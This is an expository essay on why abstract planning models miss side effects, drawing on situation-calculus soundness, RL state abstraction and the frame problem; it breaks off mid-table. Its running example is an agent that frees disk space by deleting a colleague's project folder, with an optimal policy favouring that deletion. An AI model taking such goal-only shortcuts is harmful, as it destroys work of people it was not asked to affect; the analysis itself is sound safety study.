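m(disk-ok) = use < 90%

where the question mark is a test, the semicolon means "then" and the bar is a choice.

A high-level situation matches a low-level one if they agree on every high-level fluent after translation. For the high-level theory to be a sound abstraction, every possible world that satisfies the low-level axioms needs a high-level counterpart that meets these conditions:

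1. The starting situations match.
2. Whenever a high-level action is possible in a matching pair of situations, some refinement of it is possible too, and carrying out both leads to another matching pair.
3. Whenever a refinement of a high-level action is possible in a matching pair, so is the action, and carrying out both leads to another matching pair.

The guarantee for planning follows from this definition. Let α be a sequence of high-level actions and φ any condition in the high-level language. If the high-level theory entails that α is executable and that φ holds afterwards, the low-level theory entails

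∃s. Do(m(α), S₀, s) ∧ m(φ)[s]

This means that some executable refinement of the plan leads from the starting situation S₀ to a situation s in which the translation of φ is true. Banihashemi and colleagues also prove that all completed refinements of α agree on every high-level condition, so if one achieves φ, they all do. The agent can therefore refine the plan one step at a time without backtracking, which provides the independence that Korf's saving requires. However, if the low-level theory leaves some facts open, different refinements may work in different possible worlds, so the agent can know that a suitable refinement exists without knowing which one.

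The disk model with the single fluent disk-ok meets the definition. At the start, disk-ok is false and free-space is possible at both levels. Either choice in the program brings disk use below 90%, which makes disk-ok true at both levels. Free-space is then no longer possible at either level, because the test at the start of its program fails. So the guarantee holds, and every refinement of free-space frees enough space, including one that deletes the project folder.

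The theorem gives no information about the project folder because it covers only conditions φ in the high-level language. The only fluent in that language is disk-ok, so every translated condition is about whether disk use is below 90%.

An automated proof of soundness has the same limit. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, use a related definition of soundness for plans that solve a whole family of problems. Their program verified abstractions for all seven test domains in seconds. One of their example plans clears a block A by repeatedly moving the top block of the tower above it to the table. The plan works for a tower of any height, but it also takes the tower apart, and a coarse model that only counted the blocks above A would not record their original order.

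### What a soundness check can detect

A soundness check is more useful for detecting side effects when the high-level vocabulary includes the affected fluent. Suppose we add project-exists to the coarse disk model and translate it as the low-level fluent of the same name. The two refinements of free-space now leave project-exists with different values, which cannot happen in a sound abstraction. The check therefore fails whether or not the designer listed the folder's deletion as an effect of free-space.

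A soundness check can also detect small effects that add up. Banihashemi and colleagues' test requires the translated high-level successor state axioms to hold in every situation the agent can reach by refining high-level actions. In one such situation, the disk is at 89%, and another 1% of temporary files makes disk-ok false. Testing each action only once, from the starting state, would miss this.

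They also give an example of an unlisted effect that occurs only in some circumstances. An action A makes a fluent P true. In the low-level theory, A also makes R true if Q holds, while in the high-level theory nothing changes R. Q is false at the start in the high-level theory, but the low-level theory leaves it open. On the server, A could be deleting the cache, Q could be that the cache contains a link to the project folder, and R could be that the project is lost because the deletion follows the link. If there is no such link, the two theories never disagree, but the abstraction is still unsound because a sound one must fit every starting state that the low-level theory allows.

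Banihashemi and colleagues suggest two remedies when refinements of a high-level action lead to different high-level results. The designer can switch to more abstract fluents, so that the results become the same, or split the action into several. In the disk example, splitting would give one action that frees space by deleting the project folder and another that frees it by deleting the cache and logs, each with a correct list of effects. Switching to more abstract fluents would mean removing project-exists again. Both remedies can make the abstraction sound, but removing project-exists does so by leaving the side effect out of the high-level model.

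Removing it only works if no other high-level action needs the folder. If build-project is still in the model, the two refinements of free-space also differ in whether build-project can follow, which violates soundness whatever the vocabulary. A sound abstraction therefore has to track differences that affect which high-level actions the agent can perform later, but it can leave out a folder that only a colleague needs.

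A program can sometimes derive the coarse theory from the detailed one, which avoids relying on a designer to get it right. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction in the Situation Calculus*, do this for a restricted class of low-level programs and mappings. They use an operation that logicians call forgetting. If T is a theory, Q is a set of symbols to remove and φ is any sentence without those symbols, then

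T ⊨ φ if and only if forget(T, Q) ⊨ φ

The reduced theory keeps every conclusion of the original that doesn't mention a removed symbol. This would rule out an unlisted effect on a fluent that remains. But if project-exists is one of the removed symbols, even a perfect reduction cannot show whether the folder still exists.

All these checks need a detailed theory to compare with the coarse one, and they can take a lot of computation. Banihashemi and colleagues report that a system by Luo can check in reasonable time whether a sound and complete abstraction exists for medium-sized instances of standard planning problems. They also report that theories with infinitely many states may require general theorem proving.

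The guarantee has the same scope when actions have uncertain outcomes. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, treat each action as a choice by the agent followed by a reaction from the environment, such as a tire going flat during a drive. A strong plan reaches the goal however the environment reacts. If the agent has a strong plan at the high level and can always complete each high-level action at the low level, then some refinement of the plan is a strong plan for the translated goal. The guarantee now covers more possible outcomes, but the goal is still a condition in the high-level language.

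### Planning hierarchies and the goal

Researchers had studied planning at several levels long before this framework existed. Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes how ABSTRIPS, Earl Sacerdoti's planner from 1974, removed some preconditions from the actions and found a plan for the easier problem. It then inserted further actions to satisfy the preconditions it had ignored. With badly chosen levels, satisfying the preconditions of the first abstract action could be harder than solving the original problem from scratch. Researchers therefore looked for properties that would make a hierarchy useful:

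- Upward solution: if a detailed solution exists, so does an abstract one.
- Ordered monotonicity: roughly, the planner can derive any detailed solution from some abstract solution whose actions stay in the plan and remain relevant to it.
- Downward refinement: the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one.

A solution only has to reach the goal, so these properties do not depend on what else the solution changes. In the disk example, downward refinement holds because free-space has a refinement that works. It would still hold even if the only thing the agent could delete was the project folder.

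In Helmert's example, a postal service has to move a parcel from location C in one city to location G in another. In any good plan, a car takes the parcel to the highway, a truck takes it to the other city, and a second car delivers it. A planner can settle this outline first and work out the vehicles' movements later, because the parcels depend on the vehicles but not vice versa.

Craig Knoblock turned this idea into a test. In it, an arrow leads from one variable to another if some action that changes the second has a precondition on the first. Knoblock proved in 1994 that the hierarchy has ordered monotonicity if no path of arrows leads from a variable the abstract level keeps to one it drops. In the postal example, the arrows lead from vehicles to parcels, so a planner can safely drop the vehicles.

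"Safely" here means that the agent can fill in the vehicles' movements without spoiling the parcel plan. The outline does not show where the vehicles end up. The first city has two cars, one at A and one at B, and either can fetch the parcel from C. The car that fetches it will be at the highway when it unloads the parcel, and someone at A or B may find their car gone. Knoblock's test does not check for this because neither car's final position is part of the goal.

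ABSTRIPS removed the chosen propositions only from the preconditions, while some later systems also removed them from the effects. Helmert does not distinguish the two methods, because the difference matters for planning only in subtle cases. Leaving the effects in is better for detecting side effects, because the planner can then detect every change listed for the abstract actions. It still cannot detect what the actions it inserts later will change.

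Downward refinement rarely holds in practice, so Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang developed a planner that favours hierarchies in which an abstract plan has a high estimated chance of being refinable. This is sensible for finding plans quickly, but it may make side effects harder to predict. A high-level action with many refinements is more likely to have one that works, but its refinements can also differ more in what else they change.

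### Abstractions that lose nothing the reward measures

Reinforcement learning has a more exact way to say that an abstraction loses nothing important. In this field, an agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and tries to maximize its total reward. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared different ways of merging states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)

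David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), summarizes their results for five types of abstraction. The strictest is called model-irrelevance. It merges two states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every group c of merged states,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′∈c} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′∈c} T(s′ | s₂, a)

Here R is the reward and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after doing a in s. Both states must give the same reward for each action and lead to each group with the same probability. The loosest type merges any two states in which the optimal policy chooses the same action. Li and colleagues proved that all of the five types except the loosest preserve the optimal policy, so an agent that plans with the merged states can do as well as one that plans with the original states.

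Suppose the agent on the server gets a reward of 1 for the action that brings disk use below 90%, after which the task ends. In one final state the project folder is gone, and in another the cache and logs are gone. In both states, no further action earns a reward or changes the state. The two states therefore meet even the strictest criterion for merging, so a lossless abstraction for this reward can treat a server with the project folder and a server without it as the same.

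The optimal policy that the abstraction preserves may be the harmful one. Agents usually discount later rewards slightly, for example by a factor of 0.99 per step. Deleting the project folder takes one action and earns 1. Deleting the cache and then the logs earns 0.99, because the reward comes only after the second action. The optimal policy is therefore to delete the project folder.

If the owner later adds a reward for keeping the folder, the two final states no longer give the same reward, and the old abstraction is no longer lossless. An agent that has kept only the merged states cannot represent the new reward and must go back to the detailed states. An abstraction of this type can drop anything that affects neither the reward nor the transitions between groups. That can include a folder that matters to its owner, if the reward doesn't account for it.

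*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample to the claim in Li and colleagues' 2006 theorem that, under model-irrelevance, merged states have equal values for any policy. The claim can fail when a policy uses detail that the abstraction discards. In the counterexample, two equivalent states lead to two further equivalent states, where the policy chooses different actions and so earns different rewards. The result about preserving optimal behaviour still holds, because an optimal policy does equally well from equivalent states.

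The limit matters for agents that plan coarsely and leave the details to another program. A clean-up routine that deletes the oldest folder first depends on the folders' dates, which the planner's model may leave out. Two servers that the model represents only as "full" can then lose different folders and need different numbers of deletions. The planner may therefore mispredict both what the step will change and how long it will take.

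### Moving between levels

An agent could keep both a coarse and a detailed model and consult the detailed one when necessary. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses why this is difficult. Such an agent is smaller than its world and needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs. The paper compares its situation to having several probabilistic models of the world at different levels of accuracy. Limited computing power forces the agent to use mostly the less accurate ones, so it has to decide when to switch to a more accurate one. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory does not explain well how to make that decision.

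The coarse model is often a poor guide to when the agent should switch to a more detailed one. If project-exists is missing from the coarse model, free-space looks as harmless as any other step, so an agent that examines details when the coarse model shows a risk to something valuable has no reason to examine this step. It would need another reason, such as a rule that it must always examine steps that delete files. Such a rule depends on someone recognizing in advance that deletion is risky.

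Demski and Garrabrant also observe that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be acceptable, because high-level models are only approximations, or it may be a sign that one of the models needs revision. It can also help detect side effects. If the coarse model contains project-exists but does not list the folder's deletion as an effect of free-space, it predicts that the folder still exists, while the detailed model predicts that it is gone. Comparing the two predictions reveals the mistake. If the coarse model has no such fluent, it makes no prediction about the folder for the detailed model to contradict, and the two models can agree on every fluent they share.

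Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. They see this as an advantage, because people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes, but it also means that a model can be too detailed to show a side effect. At the level of storage blocks, deleting the project folder and deleting the cache look much the same, because the system marks some blocks as free in both cases. The loss of the project is visible only in a model that includes folders, and its importance only in one that represents what the folder contains and who needs it.

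### Where the missing effect is represented

To find an omitted effect, it helps to know whether the agent's models represent it at the planning level, only at a finer level, or not at all.

The coarse model represents an effect if it contains both the affected fluent and information about what changes it. After the designer splits free-space into two actions, the plan shows that one of them deletes the project folder. If the agent chooses that action anyway, it disregards the effect. The agent may also fail to work out an effect that the model represents. For example, if the model contains the number of backups and how each step changes that number, the agent can add up the changes and find that no backups will be left. It will miss the loss if it checks each step only against the starting state.

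Many of the side effects that coarse plans miss in this section's examples appear only in more detailed models. Those models include the project folder, the positions of the cars and the order of the blocks in the tower. An agent may have such a model, but coarse planning saves time because the agent doesn't consult those details. The agent may find the effect when it refines the step, or a program may be able to compute it earlier. Either way, the search has to check what each refinement changes as well as whether it reaches the goal.

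Some effects are missing from every level of the model. The 2023 flat-tire model has a fluent for whether a location has a spare tire, and an action that uses the spare to fix a flat. No action in the detailed axioms changes that fluent, so in the model the spare is still there after the agent has used it. This doesn't affect the agent in the example, which never revisits a location, but the next driver with a flat tire would find no spare. A soundness proof cannot reveal the omission, because it compares the high-level theory with these same axioms.

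One action can have effects of all these types. Suppose the coarse model shows that the agent will delete the project folder, and the detailed model shows which files are in it. If neither model represents whether other copies exist, the agent cannot tell that one of those files is a colleague's only copy of a dataset. Searching the detailed model for further losses would find none, just as it would if every file had a backup.

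## Can an agent know that it has considered enough consequences?

An agent can know every fact it needs to predict a side effect and still miss the effect because it never combines those facts. If it tries to combine all its facts, it may never act. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this difficulty with a story about three robots, each designed to correct the faults of the one before.

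In the story, a robot's spare battery is in a locked room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb set to go off soon. The robot works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, but this will also bring out the bomb.

### Dennett's three robots

The robot R1 pulls the wagon out at once, and the bomb comes with it. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon but does not work out that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb. It is wrongly designed to treat the intended effect of an action as the only effect. Dennett finds the same error in the STRIPS convention that nothing changes except what the action's definition lists. Under that convention, if a person carries a plate with a turkey sandwich on it to the table, the sandwich stays in the kitchen unless the definition of carrying includes what is on the plate.

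The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the implications of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. R1D1 has no order of priority and no rule for stopping. It can never finish, because a program that can count and compare can always find another true and useless statement to prove.

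The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still adding to a list of thousands of implications it must ignore when the bomb goes off. It fails because it tests each implication for relevance only after deriving it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labelling as well. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argues that adding axioms about relevance would not help because an axiom in a deductive system can only permit further conclusions. The unwanted theorems would remain, and the system would also derive new theorems stating that they are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that an agent has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

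More accurate predictions would not save R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it knows the probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the probability for the bomb among all the others in time. Dennett denies that the frame problem is the problem of induction, which is about what to believe given the evidence, because an agent could believe exactly what it should and still fail to use the relevant belief.

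### Fodor's argument

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. Applied to an agent checking a plan, his argument runs as follows:

1. Anything the agent knows may bear on the consequences of an action.
2. A process that finishes in a reasonable time must restrict what it consults.
3. Therefore, no such process can be sure that it has considered every consequence that matters.

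Fodor's word for the property in the opening premise is "isotropic". He supported the premise by comparing everyday reasoning with science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels deny that this comparison is useful, while *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends a modified version of it.

For planning, small changes to Dennett's story support the premise well enough without the comparison. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, points out that if the battery were on the floor, the robot could pick it up and the bomb on the wagon would not matter. Temperature is irrelevant in the original story, but if it were −100°C outside the room, the cold would freeze the bomb and the robot could safely pull out the wagon. Whether a fact matters depends on other facts, so nobody can list the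 relevant ones in advance for every situation.

The premise is false for a closed domain such as chess, where designers know in advance everything that could be relevant. A planner whose model has 1,000 fluents can compute all 1,000 values after an action and then stop, without proving arbitrary theorems about wheels as R1D1 does. If the model includes a law that things on a wagon move with it, one of those values will be the bomb's new position. The planner can therefore be certain that it has finished, but only for the fluents on its list. Fodor's argument applies to agents whose knowledge isn't confined to a fixed list, and to anyone asking whether a planner's list is long enough.

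### Can a program search everything it knows?

Fodor defended the premise about restriction by saying that a person's beliefs are "vastly too large a space to have to search" when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, reply that nobody has shown this. In computer science, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. Fodor claims only that the number of beliefs is large, but a search through a large store can be fast. Finding an item in a balanced, sorted tree of n items takes about log₂ n comparisons, so finding one among a trillion facts would take about 40.

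An index of this kind would help R1. If the robot stored objects by what they rest on and looked up everything on an object before moving it, one lookup would return the battery and the bomb, and the robot wouldn't have to prove anything about walls. This rule catches a class of side effects with little computation.

Looking up what is on the wagon finds the bomb because the designer chose the right question. If the bomb were fixed to the wall and wired to go off when the wagon moved, the same lookup would miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that it is a mystery how a reasoner could work out that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

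Shanahan and Baars themselves raise a harder case, in which the relevant fact must be inferred from several stored facts, none of which looks relevant. They set this case aside because people also miss such implications, and their question is how people select information as well as they do. That reply is fair in a theory of human thought, but it is less helpful for checking plans, because many side effects are implications of this sort.

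McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy avoids the search by having the program leave alone whatever it has no reason to update. According to the encyclopedia, most symbolic AI programs use some variant of this strategy. It is fast, but Fodor asks when a program is entitled to leave the rest alone, since it could do so safely only if it had already found everything that changes. R1 in effect follows this strategy, updating the positions of the wagon and the battery but not of the bomb. McDermott replies that people make mistakes too, although they are much cleverer than robots. This reply gives up the guarantee that Fodor says is unavailable, so it does not refute him.

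### Many specialists instead of one searcher

Shanahan and Baars also call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd", because the robot works through a long list one item at a time. Their alternative is global workspace theory, which Baars developed as an account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialist processes run in parallel, each responding to its own kind of information. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and the system broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. For example, someone sees an elephant in an inkblot because a process that responds to elephant shapes was active all along and won the competition. The person need not have first asked whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly.

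In the wagon example, one process might respond to explosives and another to objects about to move. The process for explosives would produce a strong signal as soon as the robot considered moving the bomb, without a central program having to check for bombs. This would remove the delay that destroyed R1D1 and R2D1.

The evidence that such a system can cope with a very large memory is mixed. Shanahan and Baars examine programs that search memory for analogies, since an analogy can connect any two subjects. One program, ARCS, has a worst-case running time proportional to n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored candidates and m is the number of statements in the largest of them. Doubling the number of candidates could therefore quadruple the time. They concede that ARCS gives their case only modest support, although it did better than the worst case in tests on a fairly small memory. Another program,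 MAC/FAC, applies a fast, crude filter to the whole memory and then compares the few remaining candidates carefully. This design is better than R2D1's because it filters before doing the slow work. However, the program never carefully compares anything that the filter removed.

A workspace has a similar limit. It can respond to a side effect only if some specialist detects that kind of effect and produces a signal strong enough to win. Shanahan and Baars make a good case that a process open to information of every kind need not be hopelessly slow. But their architecture gives an agent no way to know that its specialists cover every kind of side effect.

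### Stopping without certainty

The usual reply to Fodor's conclusion is that rational agents do not need certainty. In Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, people with limited time and memory look for options that are good enough. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, apply a similar idea to belief. In their example, a host planning dinner for Granny chooses osso bucco because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for the dish. The host does not recall that she once complained about the quality of veal. People always use only some of the relevant evidence, so nobody is rational by Fodor's standard.

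Sperber and Wilson propose that people weigh how much a piece of information would affect their beliefs against the effort of processing it. They suggest that several lines of thought compete for resources at once. A line gets more effort while its results are increasing and, after a short grace period, less if they are falling off. This answers Hamlet's question of when to stop thinking, but they admit that the method would end some lines of thought that had great hidden potential.

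R1D1 shows why that matters. Suppose it followed this rule and gave up on deduction after a run of useless results. It would prove its theorems about walls and wheels, conclude that further thought was not worth the effort, and pull out the wagon with the bomb on it, as R1 did. The robot needs a good order in which to consider consequences more than it needs a stopping rule.

Sperber and Wilson propose beginning with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. In people, this tends to be relevant because evolution and learning have shaped what they notice. For example, they pay more attention to approaching objects than to receding ones. A designed agent has this advantage only if its designers or its training provide it.

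We can also state the stopping decision as a calculation. Suppose the next check has a probability p of revealing an avoidable loss L, and the check costs c. It is worth making if

pL > c

If the loss would be £1,000 and a check costs one penny, the agent should keep checking as long as p, the probability that the next check prevents the loss, is above 1 in 100,000. An agent that follows this rule can have a good reason to stop even though it knows it may have missed something. But it has to estimate p, and its estimate will probably be too low if it has never come across that kind of accident.

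Fodor replies to all such proposals that someone still has to draw the heuristic boundary, and that pointing to human limitations does not explain where it should go. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, develops this point into a dilemma. If the agent has to judge when each shortcut applies, that judgement depends on context and the original problem returns. If the agent applies the shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect what it ignores to be irrelevant. The second claim seems too strong, since a fixed rule, such as checking what is on a wagon before moving it, can do well if designers choose it from experience of the situations the agent will meet. Wheeler is right that no fixed rule will work in every situation.

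Fodor's argument also has a gap. A process can be justified in ignoring facts it has not examined if one general reason covers them all. For example, a program that has no way to write to a disk cannot directly change any file on it, so it does not have to check the files one by one. This guarantee is only as reliable as the belief that the program cannot write to the disk, but checking that belief is a much smaller task than checking millions of files.

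Fodor later made the stronger claim that classical computation cannot account for this kind of thinking at all. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Fodor argued that a computation responds only to the form of the stored sentence, which is the same in both cases. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) reply in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that the same contribution can have different results in different settings. For example, adding three words to a text makes the word count odd if it was even and even if it was odd. Similarly, deleting a backup always leaves a server with one fewer, but leaves it with none only if that backup was the last.

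Ludwig and Schneider consider Fodor's stronger argument unsound. They think a separate empirical puzzle remains unsolved: how a machine can find relevant facts without searching nearly everything it has stored. Past failures are some evidence that the puzzle is hard, but don't prove it has no solution.

### The regress of contexts

An engineer might try to draw Fodor's boundary by giving the agent rules for what is relevant in each context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the agent must then recognize which context it is in. A program can see two dots in a picture as eyes only if it has already recognized a face. It can recognize a face only if it has picked out features such as shape and hair from the shadows, and these count as relevant only in a broader context, such as a domestic scene where it can expect faces. The program must recognize that context by the features relevant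 to it, which depend on a still broader context, and so on without end.

Wheeler makes the same point about shortcuts that an agent keeps in memory. The agent needs further shortcuts to choose the right one. Terence Horgan and John Tienson add that it is unclear when the agent should judge whether an item is relevant. If it retrieves the item first, it is in R2D1's position, but it is hard to see how it could judge an item before retrieving it.

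These arguments hold for an agent that has to justify every selection with another rule. A designer can end the regress by having some rules fire without the agent first deciding that they apply, but these rules will sometimes fire in the wrong situation or fail to fire in the right one. In a closed world, a designer can anticipate those cases. Wheeler argues that AI researchers had mostly avoided the frame problem by working in such worlds, and that their methods would fail in a world with an indefinite number of changing contexts.

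In Dreyfus's alternative, which draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, a skilled person enters a situation already prepared for what normally turns up in it and does not first build a description and search it. Wheeler splits the problem in two. Acting fluently within one context could depend on special-purpose links between perception and action, like those Rodney Brooks built into his robots from the 1980s on. Moving between an open-ended range of contexts would need what Wheeler calls continuous reciprocal causation, in which a system's many parts continuously influence one another, so that each part's contribution depends on what the others are doing.

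Dreyfus accepted only part of this. He said that Brooks's robots avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model, in which past experience shapes the patterns that brain activity settles into. The encyclopedia objects that Dreyfus does not explain how a person's background familiarity with the world picks out what is relevant. Wheeler's proposal is more specific about the mechanism, but parts that influence one another won't necessarily settle on the right response.

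Skill has a further weakness in detecting side effects. According to Heidegger, a person using a tool notices it when it breaks, goes missing or gets in the way, all of which disturb the person's own activity. A side effect may not disturb that activity. For example, a bomb on a wagon doesn't interfere with pulling the wagon.

### Do neural networks escape the problem?

Philosophers disagree about how much neural networks help with the frame problem. Networks learn from examples and need not store facts as sentences or select them by explicit rules, which might let them avoid the problem. W. F. G. Haselager and J. F. H. van Rappard argued in 1998 that it arises for networks as well. Shanahan and Baars report that the argument depends on the systematicity of thought, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The argument requires a network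 that explains this ability to combine its information freely, so the network needs a way to determine which combinations are worth making. Wheeler also groups networks with classical AI, on the grounds that researchers in both fields explain intelligence by internal representations and have mostly tested their systems in restricted worlds.

A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it cannot go on deducing forever like Dennett's robot R1D1 or listing things to ignore like his R2D1. Training has already determined how strongly each part of the input affects the output, so the network does not need a rule to identify the context, and Dreyfus's regress does not arise.

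A language model can still fail as R1 did. It may plan to pull out the wagon even though its input mentions the bomb, and its output may not show that the bomb had no influence on the plan. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can examine more consequences, but it has to stop at some point. Training can teach it when to stop, but training that rewards only completed tasks does little to encourage further checking once the model has found a plan that works.

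Ludwig and Schneider's distinction applies here too. If finding relevant information is an empirical puzzle, a network that does it well is progress, however it works internally. But the network would still lack the certainty that Fodor's argument rules out.

### Fridgeons and the counting of changes

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, which is usually justified on the grounds that most things stay the same when an agent acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. If the vocabulary includes that predicate, even a trivial action can change a vast number of facts.

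This causes no difficulty for a formal model, which can define fridgeons in one line and derive the changes from the state of the fridge. Fodor argues that "most things stay the same" is true only for some choices of predicates, and that we cannot use the law of inertia to choose them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem for induction. He defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from past observations alone which to expect afterwards.

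Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from knowing that a particle has become a fridgeon. If we know that some food is in a fridge, however, we can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences. It is therefore better to choose predicates that belong to some causal theory. Gryz notes that an ordinary property can cause the same problem as fridgeons. Elementary particles change location even more often than they become or stop being fridgeons, and we ignore their locations because they are irrelevant to nearly everything we do. On this view, choosing predicates is another case of Dennett's problem of relevance.

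Causal consequences are not a sufficient test for side effects, although they are a sensible test for a scientific vocabulary. The owner of a wall may object to a scratch even if it leads to nothing else.

The choice of predicates also affects ordinary models without any strange concepts. Suppose a software agent can either rename a folder that holds 500 files or delete one file that has no copy. The number of changes depends on what the model records:

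| What the model records | Changes from renaming the folder | Changes from deleting the file |
|---|---|---|
| The full path of each file | 500 | 1 |
| The name of each folder, and which folder each file is in | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the contents of each file still exist | 0 | 1 |

All three models are accurate. An agent that prefers the plan with fewer changes would delete the file under the model in the top row, have no preference under the one in the middle row, and rename the folder under the one in the bottom row. A count of side effects therefore depends on how someone chose to describe the world as well as on what the plan does to it.

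### Relevance to the goal and relevance to harm

The designers of R2D1 taught it to label implications as relevant or irrelevant "to the project at hand". Other discussions of the problem also judge relevance by the robot's task. In the encyclopedia's account of the sleeping-dog strategy, a robot fetching a cup ignores spoons because its goal does not involve them. In its account of context, removing a cup matters to a tea-making robot because the robot can now fill the cup, and to a cleaning robot because the shelf underneath is now exposed.

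The bomb is an easy case for this standard, because it threatens the battery and therefore the goal. Suppose instead that there is no bomb, and the wagon carries the robot's battery and a cool box of someone's medicine that is plugged into the wall. The robot only has to fetch the battery. Pulling the wagon out unplugs the cool box, and the medicine spoils. A perfect filter for relevance to the goal would correctly discard this consequence, because the battery arrives safely either way. A faster or more accurate filter would therefore not save the medicine.

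To avoid harm, an agent needs a filter that picks out consequences someone has reason to object to, which is different from a filter for consequences that affect its goal. Some consequences pass both filters, but others pass only one. A jammed wheel affects the goal but may harm nobody, while the loss of the medicine is a harm that does not affect the goal.

A planner can usually filter consequences only by whether they matter to the goal, because the goal comes with the task. It can work backwards from the goal to find the conditions that each step needs, and treat everything else as irrelevant. It has no similar starting point for finding harms, because the people affected may not have set the task, and the agent may not have been told what they value.

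A planner can stop searching once it finds one derivation showing that its plan reaches the goal, but to show that the plan does no harm, it would have to rule out harm from every consequence. Hamlet's problem is therefore worse when checking for harm than when checking for success. Lormand attributes a similar version of the frame problem to the philosopher John Haugeland: how to keep track of the important side effects without constantly checking for them.

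Fodor's and Dreyfus's arguments give good reason to think that no general method can assure an agent in an open world that it has considered every harmful consequence, but they leave open whether it can find many of them. Dennett asks whether an agent could use some fallible method to mark the area where important side effects are likely and assume that everything else stays the same. He thinks relevance tests might do this, though not in a purely deductive system.

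People seldom trap themselves by their own actions, and Dennett also suggests that this may be due less to good planning than to what they supplement it with, namely remembered stories about people who did trap themselves and frequent checks on progress. For side effects, the stories are likely to be more useful than the checks. A progress check on the wagon would confirm that it was moving and that the battery was still on it. An agent that had learned from earlier accidents to look for cables before moving equipment would find the plug with one glance. It would still miss the harm if someone had parked the wagon there to hold a fire door open.

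## Can the effects hidden in a high-level action be computed before it is refined?

If an agent learns what free-space deletes only when it refines that step, it may already have built the rest of the plan around the step. A program could instead examine the possible refinements in advance and attach a list of their effects to the high-level action. Researchers have worked out in detail how to do this for hierarchical task networks, a form of planning in which high-level actions usually have no stated effects.

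### Hierarchical task networks

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the agent starts with a list of tasks, which can be primitive (ordinary STRIPS actions) or compound (high-level actions). The planner must replace each compound task with a sequence of other tasks, and each permitted replacement is called a method. The planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain. The resulting sequence is a solution if the agent can execute it from the starting state and doing so reaches the goal.

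*Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) uses the example of a truck that has to get to location C. The compound task get-to(C) has four methods. The truck can drive there directly from A or from B, or it can first carry out get-to(A) or get-to(B) and then drive to C. Those two tasks have similar methods, so the truck can make detours of any length and get-to(C) has infinitely many refinements.

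In the disk example, free-space has two methods. One consists of delete-project alone, and the other of delete-cache followed by delete-logs:

| Primitive task | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| delete-project | project-exists | disk-ok |
| delete-cache | cache-exists | nothing |
| delete-logs | logs-exist | disk-ok |

Each task has one precondition, which is that the thing it deletes exists. (Delete-logs can list disk-ok as an effect because in this method the cache is always gone by then.)

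HDDL, the language that the International Planning Competition used for HTN problems in 2020 and 2023, provides no way to specify the effects of a compound task. Some other formalisms let designers list these effects by hand, but the designers must then make sure that the list is complete and correct, and no single list can be correct for the free-space task.

### Guaranteed and possible effects

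Olz and colleagues compute two lists of effects before a task is refined. Guaranteed effects result from every executable refinement of the task, and possible effects result from at least one.

To define these exactly, let F be the set of all fluents and c a compound task. E(c) is the set of states in which the agent can execute some refinement of c, and R_s(c) is the set of states it can end in if it starts in s. For fluents that become false, the definitions are:

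- Guaranteed: ⋂_{s∈E(c)} ( F ∖ ⋃_{s′∈R_s(c)} s′ )
- Possible: ⋃_{s∈E(c)} ( s ∩ ⋃_{s′∈R_s(c)} (F ∖ s′) )

The first set contains the fluents that are false at the end for every starting state and every refinement. The second contains the fluents that are true in some starting state and false in some state the agent can reach from it. The definitions for fluents that become true are similar. Applied to free-space, they give this:

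| Fluent | delete-project | delete-cache, delete-logs | Effect of free-space |
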